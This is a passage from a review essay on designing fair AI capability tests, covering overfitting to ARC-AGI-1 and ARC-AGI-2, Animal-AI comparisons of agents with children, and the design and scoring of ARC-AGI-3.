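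- *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) concluded that nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, responded to how problems looked and not to what they required. None of them had extended reasoning switched on.

The older models' failures probably came partly from having to answer at once. The 2026 result shows that newer models can still be misled by appearances when they answer immediately, but not how they do with time to think. Testers should therefore run altered items both with and without that time. They should also draw a new alphabet each time, since Hodel and West's has been public since 2023 and a model may have trained on puzzles that use it.

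### Overfitting to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Chollet designed ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1, so that nobody could prepare for its individual tasks. In each task, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must infer the rule and apply it to another grid. Every task follows a different rule, and official scores come from hidden tasks. ARC-AGI-2 has the same format but more complex rules.

Chollet and colleagues now believe that models have overfitted to both versions of ARC, meaning that training on plentiful public material helps them with hidden tasks that are too similar to it. Their most direct evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Testers gave it the grids as arrays of digits, without mentioning ARC or colours. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, as in ARC's own colour code. A model assigning ten colour names to the digits at random would get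 both right about once in 90 attempts, and there was no obvious reason for colours to come up at all.

This is strong evidence that ARC material was in Gemini 3's training data, but not that the hidden tasks leaked, because the colour code and hundreds of tasks are public. Chollet and colleagues could not tell whether developers had trained on this material deliberately, or how much it had raised the scores. Researchers could investigate by reassigning the digits at random in every task. If scores fell, familiarity with the usual code must have been helping, but even if they didn't, the model could still have benefited from practice on the same kinds of rule.

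Developers can give a system extensive practice on the kinds of tasks in a hidden test without seeing the test itself. If each hidden task combined three of 50 basic operations, such as rotating a shape or filling an enclosed area, there would be 125,000 ordered combinations, and a developer could generate examples of all of them. Real ARC tasks are less regular, but the winning entry in the 2025 contest, by a team called NVARC, relied heavily on synthetic data. It also trained further on each task's examples during the test.

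CompressARC is a useful comparison because it has no previous training. It starts from random settings and learns only from the puzzle it is given, yet it solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks and 4% of those in ARC-AGI-2. Memorised training data cannot explain those successes, although its designers knew what ARC puzzles look like. A pretrained system's success on the remaining tasks might depend on knowledge from earlier training.

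Newer models have probably passed the ARC-AGI-2 scores in the January 2026 report. NVARC won with 24% at $0.20 per task. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% at $0.81 per task, and 54% at $31 per task when the company Poetiq added software that repeatedly checked and refined its answers. Between two and ten ordinary people tried each task and at least two solved it, which doesn't mean a typical person would score 100%.

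If the hidden tasks haven't leaked, even a score of 54% shows that the system can solve new puzzles of this type rather than just look up answers. But even a perfect score wouldn't show whether it could do as well on a type of puzzle that its developers hadn't practised. Mitchell's essay reports another reason for caution, from her group's work on the simpler ConceptARC puzzles. When AI models produced the right grid, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. Some of the unintended rules used numerical properties of the digits that stood for colours. ARC-AGI-3, which also has public and private sets, changed the format to interactive games.

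### When a new item removes shared knowledge

Using items that are new to a model can also make a comparison with people less fair, because it can remove knowledge that both share. People and language models both know the alphabet, so neither has to learn its order before solving a letter puzzle. If the alphabet is shuffled, both have to work from an unfamiliar order. A person can look along the printed list, while a model may have trouble keeping track of positions.

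Chollet and colleagues claim that human reasoning doesn't depend on knowledge in the way current AI reasoning does. This seems too strong, at least as a basis for designing tests. People also did worse when Lewis and Mitchell combined symbols with a harder rule, and Webb and colleagues point out that people's use of analogy varies greatly with their expertise in a field. A test that is equally unfamiliar to everyone may still be harder for one kind of subject than for another.

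Designers can partly deal with this problem by giving the model the knowledge that the altered test takes away. Suppose a model solves 90% of puzzles in the ordinary alphabet and 50% in a shuffled one. The designer could add a list showing which letters come before and after each letter. If the score rises to 85%, most of the drop came from the difficulty of using the new alphabet. If it stays at 50%, the model may have depended on memorised puzzles, though the designer should first check that it can use the list. Human participants should get the list too, in case it makes the puzzles easier for everyone.

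Another approach, used in the pigeon experiment with familiar colours, is to combine familiar things in new ways. A designer could give an agent ordinary keys, boxes and doors in an arrangement that requires a new plan. The agent can't succeed by repeating a memorised solution, and it doesn't have to work out what a key is for. This gives less protection if developers generate thousands of such arrangements for practice. Where that is the main worry, the designer needs unfamiliar objects, along with pretests to check that each agent has learned what they do.

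## Animal-AI: tests of animal cognition given to artificial agents

Animal-AI is a simulated laboratory for giving artificial agents tests from animal research. Its designers let developers train agents with every kind of object in the laboratory but kept the test layouts secret, so the tests put familiar objects into new arrangements. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) starts from three rules that psychologists follow with animals: check the baseline competences, isolate the target skill and remove stray cues, such as a smell in a maze.

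### The arena

The environment is a fenced square, 40 units on each side, with simulated gravity, friction and collisions. The agent is a ball one unit wide. At each step it can move forwards or backwards, turn six degrees left or right, do both, or do nothing. It receives an image of what is in front of it and its own speed. It can't jump or hold anything, so difficulty controlling a complicated body can't affect the results.

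Green and yellow spheres serve as food, and larger ones are worth more points. Touching a green sphere ends the episode. The agent loses points for touching a red sphere or a red patch of floor, which also ends the episode, and it keeps losing points for as long as it stays on an orange patch. It also loses points slowly throughout the episode, which gives it a reason to hurry, much as hunger does for an animal.

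An experimenter specifies a task in a text file that lists each object with its position, rotation, size and colour. The experimenter can also randomise any of these. The objects include opaque and transparent walls, ramps, tunnels and boxes that the agent can push. A detour test, for example, needs little more than a transparent wall with a green sphere behind it. The experimenter can turn off the lights too, so that the agent sees only black.

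### The 2019 competition

Beyret and colleagues released the environment together with a competition, the Animal-AI Olympics. They wrote 300 tasks in ten categories, and the competition used three variants of each task that differed in small ways, such as the starting position. Developers submitted 61 agents, most of them neural networks trained by reinforcement learning.

A small experiment by Beyret and colleagues shows why the secret layouts mattered. They used the same learning algorithm to train one agent on two-by-two mazes and another on arenas with an increasing number of randomly placed walls. The first agent solved 99% of two-by-two mazes and the second solved 64%. On circular mazes, which neither had seen, the first solved 41% and the second 39%. A test on two-by-two mazes alone would have made the first agent look like a much better navigator.

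The two agents differed only in their training, so a score on Animal-AI reflects both the algorithm and the training. Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2023), in another paper called *The Animal-AI Environment*, describe a newer version with buttons, food dispensers and the option to freeze the agent while it watches something happen. They trained an agent with a standard algorithm, PPO, for 25 million steps on one variant of every competition task. It would have come 61st out of 64, one place below an agent that acted at random. Yet the agents that came first and second in the competition, Trrrrr and ironbar, used customised versions of PPO, and ironbar had trained for only 20 million steps. A low score is therefore weak evidence of what an algorithm could learn with better training.

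A more realistic body would bring back the problem that the ball avoids. Lucas and Prémont-Schwarz (2024), in *Articulated Animal AI*, replaced the ball with a four-legged agent that has to control eight joints. They had to add a level easier than food retrieval, in which the agent just learns to move towards food directly in front of it.

### Children against the competition agents

Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues (2022) turned 40 of the tasks into an online game for *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*, with four from each category, or level. They had complete results for 54 competition agents and 59 children aged 6 to 10. They used Level 1, simple food retrieval, as a pretest and dropped 24 agents and 7 children who did badly on it, leaving 30 agents and 52 children.

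On average, the children earned 61% of the maximum points, compared with 34% for the agents. The table's second column gives the chance that a randomly chosen agent outscored a randomly chosen child, counting ties as half. The other columns give the percentile at which each of the two best agents would have ranked among the children.

| Level | Agent outscores child | ironbar | Trrrrr |
|---|---|---|---|
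| 1. Food retrieval | 35% | 97th | 46th |
| 2. Preferences between rewards | 43% | 38th | 72nd |
| 3. Obstacles | 3% | 12th | 4th |
| 4. Avoiding harmful areas | 17% | 79th | 75th |
| 5. Spatial reasoning | 13% | 33rd | 48th |
| 6. Earlier tasks with new colours or shapes | 10% | 1st | 18th |
| 7. Earlier tasks with the lights going out | 19% | 62nd | 74th |
| 8. Hidden objects | 5% | 25th | 0th |
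| 9. Number | 14% | 11th | 11th |
| 10. Causal reasoning | 25% | 32nd | 21st |

The difference between children and agents was not statistically significant on Levels 1 and 2, but it was on all the others.

The result for Level 3 suggests that many of the agents couldn't get around the walls, so their poor results on Level 8 may not show that they lacked object permanence. Level 1 was too easy to serve as a pretest for the later levels because it contains no obstacles. A fairer test of object permanence would give Level 8 only to agents that had passed Level 3, though there might have been very few of them.

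In one Level 3 detour task, the food was visible through a transparent barrier. Trrrrr and ironbar ran into the barrier and kept pushing, much as the pheasant chicks pecked at the transparent tube. Another Level 3 detour task used a Y-shaped obstacle made of blocks. Level 6 had two versions of this task with fences instead of blocks, one with the food inside the Y and one with the agent inside. Trrrrr passed the original and the version with the food inside but failed the one with the agent inside, while ironbar failed all three.

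Voudouris and colleagues suggest that the agents were using shortcuts, partly because scores across all 30 agents on the second fence version differed significantly from those on the original, while scores on the first did not. This is thin evidence, because the test statistics were 2.26 for the second version and 2.01 for the first, just either side of the significance threshold. The two versions may have been about equally hard, and the right test would be to compare them directly.

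Beyret and colleagues had assumed that people would score close to 100%, but the children's average score in this study was below the average pass mark. At least six children passed each task, so none of the tasks was impossible. Without the children's results, researchers would have held the agents to a standard that many children can't meet.

### Instructions, practice and video games

The children had some advantages over the agents. They watched a two-minute video about the rules, played tutorial rounds as often as they liked, had twice as long for each task and could learn from one task to the next. The agents had other advantages, including millions of steps of training and an exact reading of their speed.

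Better command of the controls probably doesn't explain most of the gap, because it should have helped the children on Levels 1 and 2 as well. Practice during the test is harder to rule out for the later levels, because all the children played the levels in the same order and so had the most practice by the time they reached the hardest tasks. But the gap was already very large on Level 3, when they had played only eight test tasks.

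Prior experience of video games clearly affected the children's scores. The children fell into two loose groups by performance, and those who often played joystick-controlled games were more likely to be in one of them. Age made no clear difference, which is surprising for a test of cognitive abilities in children aged 6 to 10. Skill at games may therefore account for much of the variation among the children. The researchers asked parents how often their children played, so they could compare the agents with only the children who rarely play to see how much of the gap between children and agents this skill explains.

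Even if the gap between children and agents remained, it would not show that children reason better in general. The children had years of experience moving around real objects, which the agents lacked. Some children may also have had help, since they played at home without a researcher present. Because the developers kept their training methods private, Voudouris and colleagues caution that the result may not extend to reinforcement learning as a whole.

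### A hidden reward in all its conditions

The competition included only a few tests of each skill, and the comparison with children used just four tasks on hidden objects. *Evaluating object permanence in embodied agents using the animal-AI environment* introduced O-PIAAGETS, a battery with more than 12,000 tasks on object permanence alone. Many of them are variants of the same few experiments.

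One task comes from an experiment with young chicks. The agent is frozen in place while food rolls from the centre of the arena to one side, and then it can move. The conditions are as follows:

- **Control:** the food stays visible after it stops.
- **Hidden food:** the food ends up behind a wall.
- **Blackout:** the lights go out while the food is still equally far from both sides. When they come back on, the agent has to work out where the food went.
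- **Different walls:** there is a wall on each side, a wall on one side only, or one wall that is too low to hide the food. The last two allow the agent to find the food by elimination.

Without the blackout, an agent could go to where it last saw the food and search from there, even if it didn't represent the food as still existing. After a blackout, that place is near the middle of the arena, so searching from there doesn't help.

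Going behind the largest wall is another shortcut that would still work on many of these trials, so the battery includes two tasks where it fails. In the cup task, food drops into one of three areas behind walls of equal width, and the agent climbs a ramp into one area and can't get out again. In the grid task, food falls into one of 4, 8 or 12 holes in the floor, and there are no walls. The controls use transparent or missing walls in the cup task and shallow holes in the grid task.

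Going to the last place where the food was visible does work for cups and holes, so an agent could pass many trials of every type by switching between the two shortcuts. Neither shortcut works in a blackout with equal walls on both sides, so it would be useful to report scores on those trials separately. As a further check, *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) used "fraudster" agents, written to look as if they had object permanence without having it.

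### Agents that failed before the main test

In *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Voudouris, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave these three tasks to 30 children aged 4 to 7 and to several kinds of agent. Some acted at random. A rule-following agent headed for any food it could see and went round walls, but had no memory. The researchers also trained ten agents, five with PPO and five with Dreamer-v3, an algorithm that learns to predict how its environment will change. All ten trained on the basic tasks, such as reaching food on a platform, and some also trained on control tasks or hidden-food tasks.

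The agents faced 4,202 tasks, including 1,830 with hidden food. The children played a small selection, including 38 with hidden food. The table gives the percentage of tasks passed, with a selection of the trained agents:

| | Basic | Cups: visible / hidden | Grid: visible / hidden | Rolling food: visible / hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 99 | 47 / 61 | 71 / 69 | 71 / 68 |
| Rule-following agent | 99 | 42 / 11 | 58 / 4 | 68 / 49 |
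| Random agents | 34 | 13 / 7 | 9 / 3 | 7 / 3 |
| PPO 1 (basic training only) | 75 | 5 / 0 | 28 / 0 | 12 / 0 |
| Dreamer 1 (basic training only) | 80 | 4 / 2 | 44 / 4 | 13 / 7 |
| Dreamer 3 (plus all control tasks) | 18 | 1 / 0 | 70 / 6 | 41 / 21 |
| Dreamer 4 (plus some control and hidden tasks) | 11 | 6 / 7 | 21 / 6 | 27 / 25 |

Eight of the ten trained agents did no better than random agents on the basic tasks, even though they had trained on them. Agents with more varied training tended to do worse on these tasks. We can't infer anything about any trained agent's memory from the cup task, because none passed more than 7% of the control trials, where the food was in plain view.

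A matched comparison can mislead when scores are this low. Dreamer 4 passed 27% of the rolling-food trials when the food was visible and 25% when it was hidden. Weaknesses that limited both scores are a more likely explanation for the small gap than excellent object permanence, since Dreamer 4 passed only 11% of the basic tasks and had trained on some hidden-food tasks.

The clearest evidence comes from Dreamer 1 on the grid. It passed most of the basic tasks, but its grid score fell from 44% with visible food to 4% with hidden food. An agent that steered equally well but picked a hole at random would pass about 11% of trials with 4 holes and 4% with 12, so Dreamer 1 showed no sign of knowing where the food was. It may not have been choosing a hole at all, because an agent that has learned only to approach visible food has no reason to approach a hole that looks empty. The researchers recorded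 the agents' paths, which would show whether Dreamer 1 went to the wrong hole or to none, but they reported only pass rates in this paper.

The rule-following agent has no memory and, as expected, failed most of the trials with cups and holes. However, it passed 49% of the trials in which rolling food was hidden, probably because there were at most two walls to look behind. A score of 50% on that task is therefore not evidence of object permanence, even though it would be far above the score from random play. Voudouris and colleagues sensibly required an agent to beat the rule-following agent as well as the random agents.

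The children beat it on all three hidden-food tasks, and hiding the food barely affected their scores on two of them. On the cup task they scored higher with hidden food than with visible food, though not significantly. This may be because they played the visible-food control tasks in the tutorial, while still learning to use the controller, and the hidden-food tasks afterwards. Their control scores are therefore a poor measure of how well they could steer during the main test.

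The researchers concluded that the trained agents did not have robust object permanence, at least with these settings and training materials. That is fair, but we would expect the same results from most of the agents whether or not they could keep track of hidden objects. A better use of the computing time might have been to train two or three agents until they passed the basic and control tasks, and only then hide the food.

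### Language models at the controls

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about walls and hidden objects, which might help them avoid this problem. In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) let three models control the agent: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model made three attempts at each of the 40 tasks from the comparison with children. The model received a picture, wrote down its reasoning and replied with a command such as "Go" or "Turn", followed by a number. Once the agent had carried out the command, the model received another picture.

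The models passed some tasks on Levels 1 and 2, but only occasional ones on later levels. None did better than the ten best competition agents on any level, and the children did better than those agents. These models are now several generations old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest, but the problems with the interface would affect a newer model too.

One problem was that a model saw nothing while a command was running, so if it turned the agent by 180 degrees, it could miss food 90 degrees to the side. Another was that the researchers limited the models to 30 replies per task to save money, while children had no such limit. The instructions also told the models to give only one movement or turn per reply, and never to turn by less than 25 degrees. A heading that is 10 degrees off misses a point 20 units away by about 3.5 units, and a model could correct it within the rules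 only by turning too far and then turning back, which took two replies. Mecattaf and colleagues observed that the models often nearly lined up with the food and then went past it.

Other instructions made the tasks easier. They included warnings that food might be behind the agent and that the lights might go out, and advice to collect yellow spheres before green ones. That advice gives away much of the answer on tasks that test whether an agent will wait for a better reward.

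In a second experiment, the researchers added a worked example with pictures, to match the video the children had watched. They tried it only on the first three levels, because scores on the later ones were already close to zero. GPT-4o improved on Levels 2 and 3, Gemini got worse on both, and Claude's results were mixed. Each model made 12 attempts per level, so these changes could easily be due to chance. The example also didn't address the most obvious difficulty, steering.

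Mecattaf and colleagues acknowledge that on some tasks, controlling the agent may have been harder than the cognitive challenge. They propose training models on simple navigation first, or letting them act at every step. An easier check would be to tell the model the exact direction and distance of the food. If it still missed the food, its failures on the harder levels would be weak evidence about its common sense.

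### Points, patience and string

Animal-AI's scoring rules create some auxiliary demands. In one test of patience, a green sphere and then two yellow ones roll off a ramp. The agent earns the most by waiting for the yellow ones, because touching the green one ends the episode. An agent can fail this test because it is impatient or because it never learned that touching green ends the episode. ironbar passed this test but failed a similar one in which the lights went out, and Trrrrr did the reverse. If Trrrrr could wait in the dark, impatience probably doesn't explain its failure in the light. A pretest with both colours in plain view and no waiting would show whether an agent knew the rule.

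Developers also add rewards during training, and these can affect how an agent behaves in the test. Trrrrr's developers rewarded it for upward movement so that it would learn to climb ramps. In one hidden-food task, it circled on a large ramp instead of searching. The agent may have forgotten the food, or the training reward may have drawn it to the ramp. The points system can't distinguish these explanations. It also can't distinguish an agent that moves slowly towards the right place from one that rushes about at random, since both may run out of time.

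It is also unclear how far results from the arena apply elsewhere. Some Level 10 tasks imitate a test in which an animal pulls a string or hook to bring food within reach. Human infants can do the physical version at about 42 weeks, but children aged 6 to 10 did poorly on the simulated one. The simulated hook was too large to see all at once, and the agent can't pull, so the children had to push the hook or reverse into it. An agent's failure in the arena is therefore weak evidence that it would fail with a real string.

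Success in the arena would also leave open whether an agent can track hidden objects elsewhere. Voudouris and colleagues motivate their work on object permanence partly by the needs of self-driving cars. An agent that reliably found food behind plain walls might still lose track of a cyclist behind a van, where the scene is cluttered and the hidden object can change direction. Researchers would have to test this separately, for example by running the same driving scene with and without the van.

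## ARC-AGI-3: an interactive test built on assumed common knowledge

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 simple video games that test whether an AI agent can work out an unfamiliar environment by acting in it. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that François Chollet co-founded, released it in March 2026 to follow the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. ARC-AGI-3 deliberately requires several skills at once, whereas each Animal-AI test measures one, such as remembering where food went. It assumes that all players share some basic knowledge, and it compares agents with people who are also seeing each game for the first time.

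### A trial

The benchmark's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), describes games in which the agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo its last move or select a cell. The environment then returns a new grid, sometimes after a short animation, and nothing moves until the agent acts again.

The official prompt tells the agent only that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how to reply. It doesn't explain what the keys do or what the agent must do to win. *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes one public game in which black pieces move together with their reflections across a mirror line, and the player has to cover all the yellow targets. The third level introduces a mirror line that the player can move. Players have to discover all of this themselves.

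Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The agent can restart a level at any time. But a restart counts as an action and never takes the agent back to a completed level (Rodionov, 2026, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification to Solve ARC-AGI-3?*).

According to the technical report, the games test four capabilities:

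- **Exploration:** acting in order to obtain information.
- **Modelling:** turning observations into a model that predicts what will happen next.
- **Goal-setting:** working out which future states are worth reaching.
- **Planning and execution:** finding a route to the goal and correcting course along the way.

### What the design rules control

Most of the design rules correspond to a control that psychologists would recognise:

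| Design choice | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Turns and a handful of actions | Fast reflexes and complicated controls as auxiliary demands |
| Only Core Knowledge priors | Knowledge that some subjects have and others lack |
| No letters, numerals, familiar pictures or conventions such as green for "go" | Cues from language and culture |
| An easy first level | Not knowing how the controls work |
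| Meaningless names such as ls20 | Hints in the name of the game |
| A program-length test of novelty | One solution that works for several games |
| 25 public, 55 semi-private and 55 fully private games | Memorised games |

The benchmark's list of Core Knowledge priors leaves out number and adds simple physics, such as gravity and bouncing. Its designers check that people can play the games using this knowledge, but they don't test beforehand whether the models have it.

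The rule also doesn't exclude knowledge of video games. The first level of ls20 gives the player three lives, and r11l displays a move counter. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) reports that an early version of the software that interpreted the screen for a model treated that counter as decoration. Someone who often plays games would probably recognise it. Experience of video games affected children's scores in Animal-AI, so ARC Prize could ask its human testers how often they play and compare the results of frequent and infrequent players.

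The tutorial level resembles a pretest, except that an agent that fails it is still included in the results. Because players must complete the levels in order, each level partly serves as a pretest for the next. An agent that reaches level 4 has shown that it can use the controls and has solved simpler problems in the same game.

The designers count two games as too similar if a single program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than the two separate solutions combined. If each solution takes 100 lines, the games are too similar when a program of 100 lines or fewer solves both. This test is lenient, because two games whose solutions share 80 lines would still pass. A combined program would need those 80 lines plus 20 more for each game, or 120 in all.

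ARC Prize divided the games into sets because Chollet and colleagues found overfitting on the earlier versions. It tests commercial models on the semi-private games and keeps the fully private ones for its competition. The designers also gave the private games different mechanics from the public ones, so that practice on the public set would help less. The public set is only for demonstration, and to show this, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on it by replaying human moves. Han and colleagues tested models on the public games and acknowledge that the models may have trained on those games.

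### Checks with random play

Before a game goes to human testers, automated agents play it at random. One check runs for up to 50,000 steps to find levels that an agent can win by accident. A game passes another check only if random play beats no level after the tutorial in 1,000,000 steps.

A long run without a win is weaker evidence than it sounds. If an attempt lasts 100 steps, a run of 1,000,000 steps contains 10,000 attempts. If random play wins a level once in 10,000 attempts on average, about 37% of such runs would still contain no wins (0.9999^10,000).

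The designers therefore also map each level as a graph, in which each point is a game state and each link is an action that leads from one state to another. The software merges routes that arrive at the same state, then calculates the probability that random play will win, or a bound on that probability if the graph is too large to complete. A level is accepted only if the probability is no more than 1 in 10,000.

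The first level of ls20 has a probability of exactly 1 in 355, about 28 times the threshold. The designers accept this in a tutorial because a level that teaches the controls has to be easy. The level also has little effect on the results, since it contributes only 1/28 of the score for this seven-level game.

An agent that plays better than random might still win without understanding the game. In a 2025 preview competition, the winning system learned to predict which actions would change the picture and mostly tried those. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games. The runner-up, which built a map of the states it had visited, scored 6.71%. According to the technical report, both relied on searching widely enough to find a winning combination by chance. The scoring rules have changed, so these figures aren't comparable with current scores. However, running both systems on the final games would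 give a more demanding baseline than random play. Voudouris and colleagues used a rule-following agent as this kind of baseline in Animal-AI.

### Human calibration

Ten members of the public try each candidate game at a test centre in San Francisco. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* says they receive the same prompt as the models, learn which actions are available and hear nothing about ARC Prize or AI. They earn about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finish. They get one attempt at each game and 20 minutes to play it, with a hard cutoff at 30.

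A game qualifies only if at least two people independently finish every level. Otherwise the developers watch recordings of the attempts to see where players got stuck, then revise the game or drop it. According to the technical report, 135 of the 414 candidate games ended up in the benchmark.

This shows that some people can solve each game without training, so an AI agent's failure can't be explained by the game being unsolvable. But most people might still fail. If only 20% of the population could finish a game, there would be a 62% chance that at least two of ten testers finished it. If only 10% could, the chance would be 26%.

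In the public data, completion rates vary widely between games. All 10 players finished r11l, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35 and 2 of 12 finished sp80. Across the 25 public games, people completed 145 of 342 plays, or 42%.

ARC Prize also excluded some testers who rushed through the games and abandoned difficult ones for easier ones. The technical report attributes this to a misunderstanding of the payments, but moving on to an easier game is a sensible way to earn $5 bonuses. Excluding these testers makes sense if the aim is to find out whether a game is solvable, but it probably makes human performance look somewhat better.

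### How the score works

The score measures how few actions an agent needs, compared with people. For each level an agent completes, let h be the human baseline and a the number of actions the agent took. The level score is:

S = (h/a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

If the baseline is 10 actions and the agent takes 100, the ratio is 0.1 and the level score is its square, 1%. An agent that takes 20 actions scores 25%. Without squaring, it would score 50%, which the designers considered too generous for twice as many actions. An unfinished level scores zero.

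ARC Prize sets the baseline for a level at the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. With an even number of people, it uses the higher of the two middle counts. The baseline was the second-best player's count until April 2026, when ARC Prize changed it because an early choice in at least one level could prevent a player from completing the level in the fewest actions.

In ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, a game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number. In a six-level game, the tutorial counts for 1/21 of the score and the last level for 6/21. A game's score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so an agent that finishes only the first four of six levels can score at most 10/21 (48%), even if it beats the baseline on all four. The final score is the average over all games.

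Only actions in the game count, so an agent can reason for as long as it likes between moves without lowering its score. This fits the designers' aim of measuring how much experience an agent needs. It also means the score doesn't show whether an agent grasped a rule at once or considered thousands of possibilities before pressing a key.

The square makes low scores hard to interpret. An agent that finishes all six levels with five times as many actions as the baseline has clearly learned to play the game, but it scores only 4%. An agent that matches the baseline on the tutorial and then gets stuck scores nearly 5%, though it may have learned only how to move.

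To save money, ARC Prize also stops an agent that takes more than five times the human median number of actions on a level. The technical report calls the effect on scores negligible, since anything beyond that point would earn less than 4% of the level's credit. But an agent stopped on level 2 also cannot play the later levels. Suppose it would have needed six times the baseline on level 2 but matched people on the other five levels. The cutoff would lower its score from 91% to 5%. This may not happen often, since GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose only from 47% to 52% when Han and colleagues relaxed the limits on actions and time together.

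### What 100% means

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) states, "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." This comparison is misleading because the average tester would score far below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates an average of 48% from the published game logs.

The difference has two causes. People who fail a level don't affect its baseline, but they would score zero on that level and every later one. Of those who complete it, up to half take more actions than the baseline, and squaring magnifies the penalty. The baseline can depend on very few people. If it comes from the published plays, the baseline for the last level of bp35 is the action count of the slower of the two people who finished.

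*momom2's shortform* objects that people get 100% by definition and that the score is close to a binary measure of whether an agent matches the best human. The first objection is correct, but the second is overstated, because the baseline is now a median and an agent that needs 50% more actions than the baseline still scores 44%.

Using the average tester as the baseline would not have changed the conclusion at launch, because 0.26% is also far below the average tester's 48%. The choice of baseline matters much more for intermediate scores. A model that scored 50% on the public games would appear to be halfway to human performance, even though it had slightly outscored the average tester. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% or 99.9% on the semi-private games, depending on the harness. Publishing the distribution of human scores for each set of games would make such results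 easier to interpret.

### Contradictions in the documentation

The technical report's text limits a level score to 115%, but its printed formula limits the ratio h/a to 1.15 and then squares it, which allows a score of up to 132%.

The text, which applies the limit after squaring, is almost certainly right. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Quickstart* records an increase in the maximum level score from 100% to 115%. Han and colleagues, Banwait, and *Witness* (2026) also apply the limit after squaring, though *Witness* uses the metric for its own puzzles. The error in the printed formula doesn't change the score of an agent that never beats the baseline, but it can raise the score of a strong one. Suppose an agent matches people on the first four levels of a six-level game, then takes twice as many actions as they do on level 5 and far fewer on level 6. It scores 86% by the text and 91% by the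 printed formula.

The formula also uses five levels, although the technical report requires at least six per game. The public games have between 6 and 10 levels each, and *Schema* (2026) gives a total of 183. Anyone who calculates scores from the technical report should therefore use each game's actual number of levels.

The contradiction about difficulty is harder to resolve. The technical report (version of 20 April 2026) calls the private games significantly harder than the public ones for both people and AI. ARC Prize's later *Official Testing Policy* says the public games are harder than the semi-private ones.

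GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games. Its other reported score, 7.8%, is presumably from the semi-private set, the only one the official leaderboard uses. The gap between the scores supports the technical report, but one model is weak evidence, and ARC Prize may have revised its view after seeing results from others. Which games are hard may also vary between models.

Which set is harder matters because ARC Prize compares scores on the two sets to look for overfitting. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5 percentage points higher on the public set. If the public games are easier, that gap would be unremarkable, since a model should do better on them even if it has never seen them. If they are harder, the gap would suggest that the model has trained on them. ARC Prize could help to settle the question by publishing human completion rates for the semi-private games, without revealing the games.

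### The skills that remain joined

ARC-AGI-3 deliberately tests exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning together, because agents usually need all of them in an unfamiliar environment. A high score on unseen games is therefore evidence that an agent can do all four, at least in games with fixed rules. A low score doesn't show which ability the agent lacks, because an agent that never tries the right key may get stuck on the same level as one that can't plan five moves ahead.

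The games also require memory and perception, which aren't among the four capabilities. For example, an agent has to remember on level 5 what it learned on level 2. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3*, a web page from the preview period, listed memory among the capabilities that interactive tests measure, but the current list omits it.

The designers say the challenge should lie in reasoning, not perception. Yet people see the grid as a picture, while the official test gives models rows of numbers. When Han and colleagues replaced the numbers with images, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13% to 47%. Images may be easier for the model to perceive, or they may help with memory, because a grid of numbers takes up about 13 times as much of the model's limited context as an image. When a version of the test gave the model much better memory, it did about as well with numbers as with images.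 This suggests that the demands on perception and memory interact, so measuring either alone could mislead.

Banwait argues that the scores depend on perception rather than planning. In a single trial on the first level of ls20, Gemini 3.1 Pro used more than 200 actions without finishing when it received numbers, but needed at most 24 when it received an image. On a harder level, the model ran out of actions with only screenshots, but finished in six actions when it also had a briefing on what the objects were, how they worked and how they related to one another.

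The briefing result suggests that the model could plan once it understood the level. It doesn't show that the original problem was perception, because the briefing also supplied the rules, which the model would otherwise have had to discover by exploring and modelling.

Supplying one kind of help at a time would separate these explanations:

| What the agent receives | What it still has to do |
|---|---|
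| Nothing extra | Explore, model, find the goal and plan |
| The goal | Explore, model and plan |
| A recording of another player's unsuccessful moves | Model, find the goal and plan |
| The rules | Find the goal and plan |
| The rules and the goal | Plan |

The recording has to stop before the player wins, or it would give away the goal. If an agent scores 10% with nothing extra, 15% with the recording and 70% with the rules, it probably struggles most with modelling. If the recording alone raises the score to 70%, the agent can learn from evidence but doesn't gather enough of it. Each condition needs a fresh agent or a different game of similar difficulty, since an agent that has already played a game knows its rules. People should play in the same conditions.

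Researchers could divide the actions more roughly using the existing human data. ARC Prize estimates the fewest moves that someone who already understood a game would need to finish it, and compares this with people's best first attempts. The difference is roughly the number of moves people use to explore and learn. An agent's extra moves could also come from poor planning, so researchers would have to read its log to distinguish the causes.

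Efficient play doesn't show how an agent found its solution. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (Kim and Kim, 2026) points out that the agent may have revised a mistaken idea in response to what it saw, or just kept searching until something worked. Kim and Kim propose changing the evidence and checking whether the agent changes the corresponding part of its behaviour. In ARC-AGI-3, a designer could save a game halfway through a level and continue it in two branches, as Ye did with the office assistant. In one branch, the designer would change what one key does. After seeing the new effect, an agent that had learned what the key did should change only the steps of its plan that use that key.

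## The software around the model as a confound

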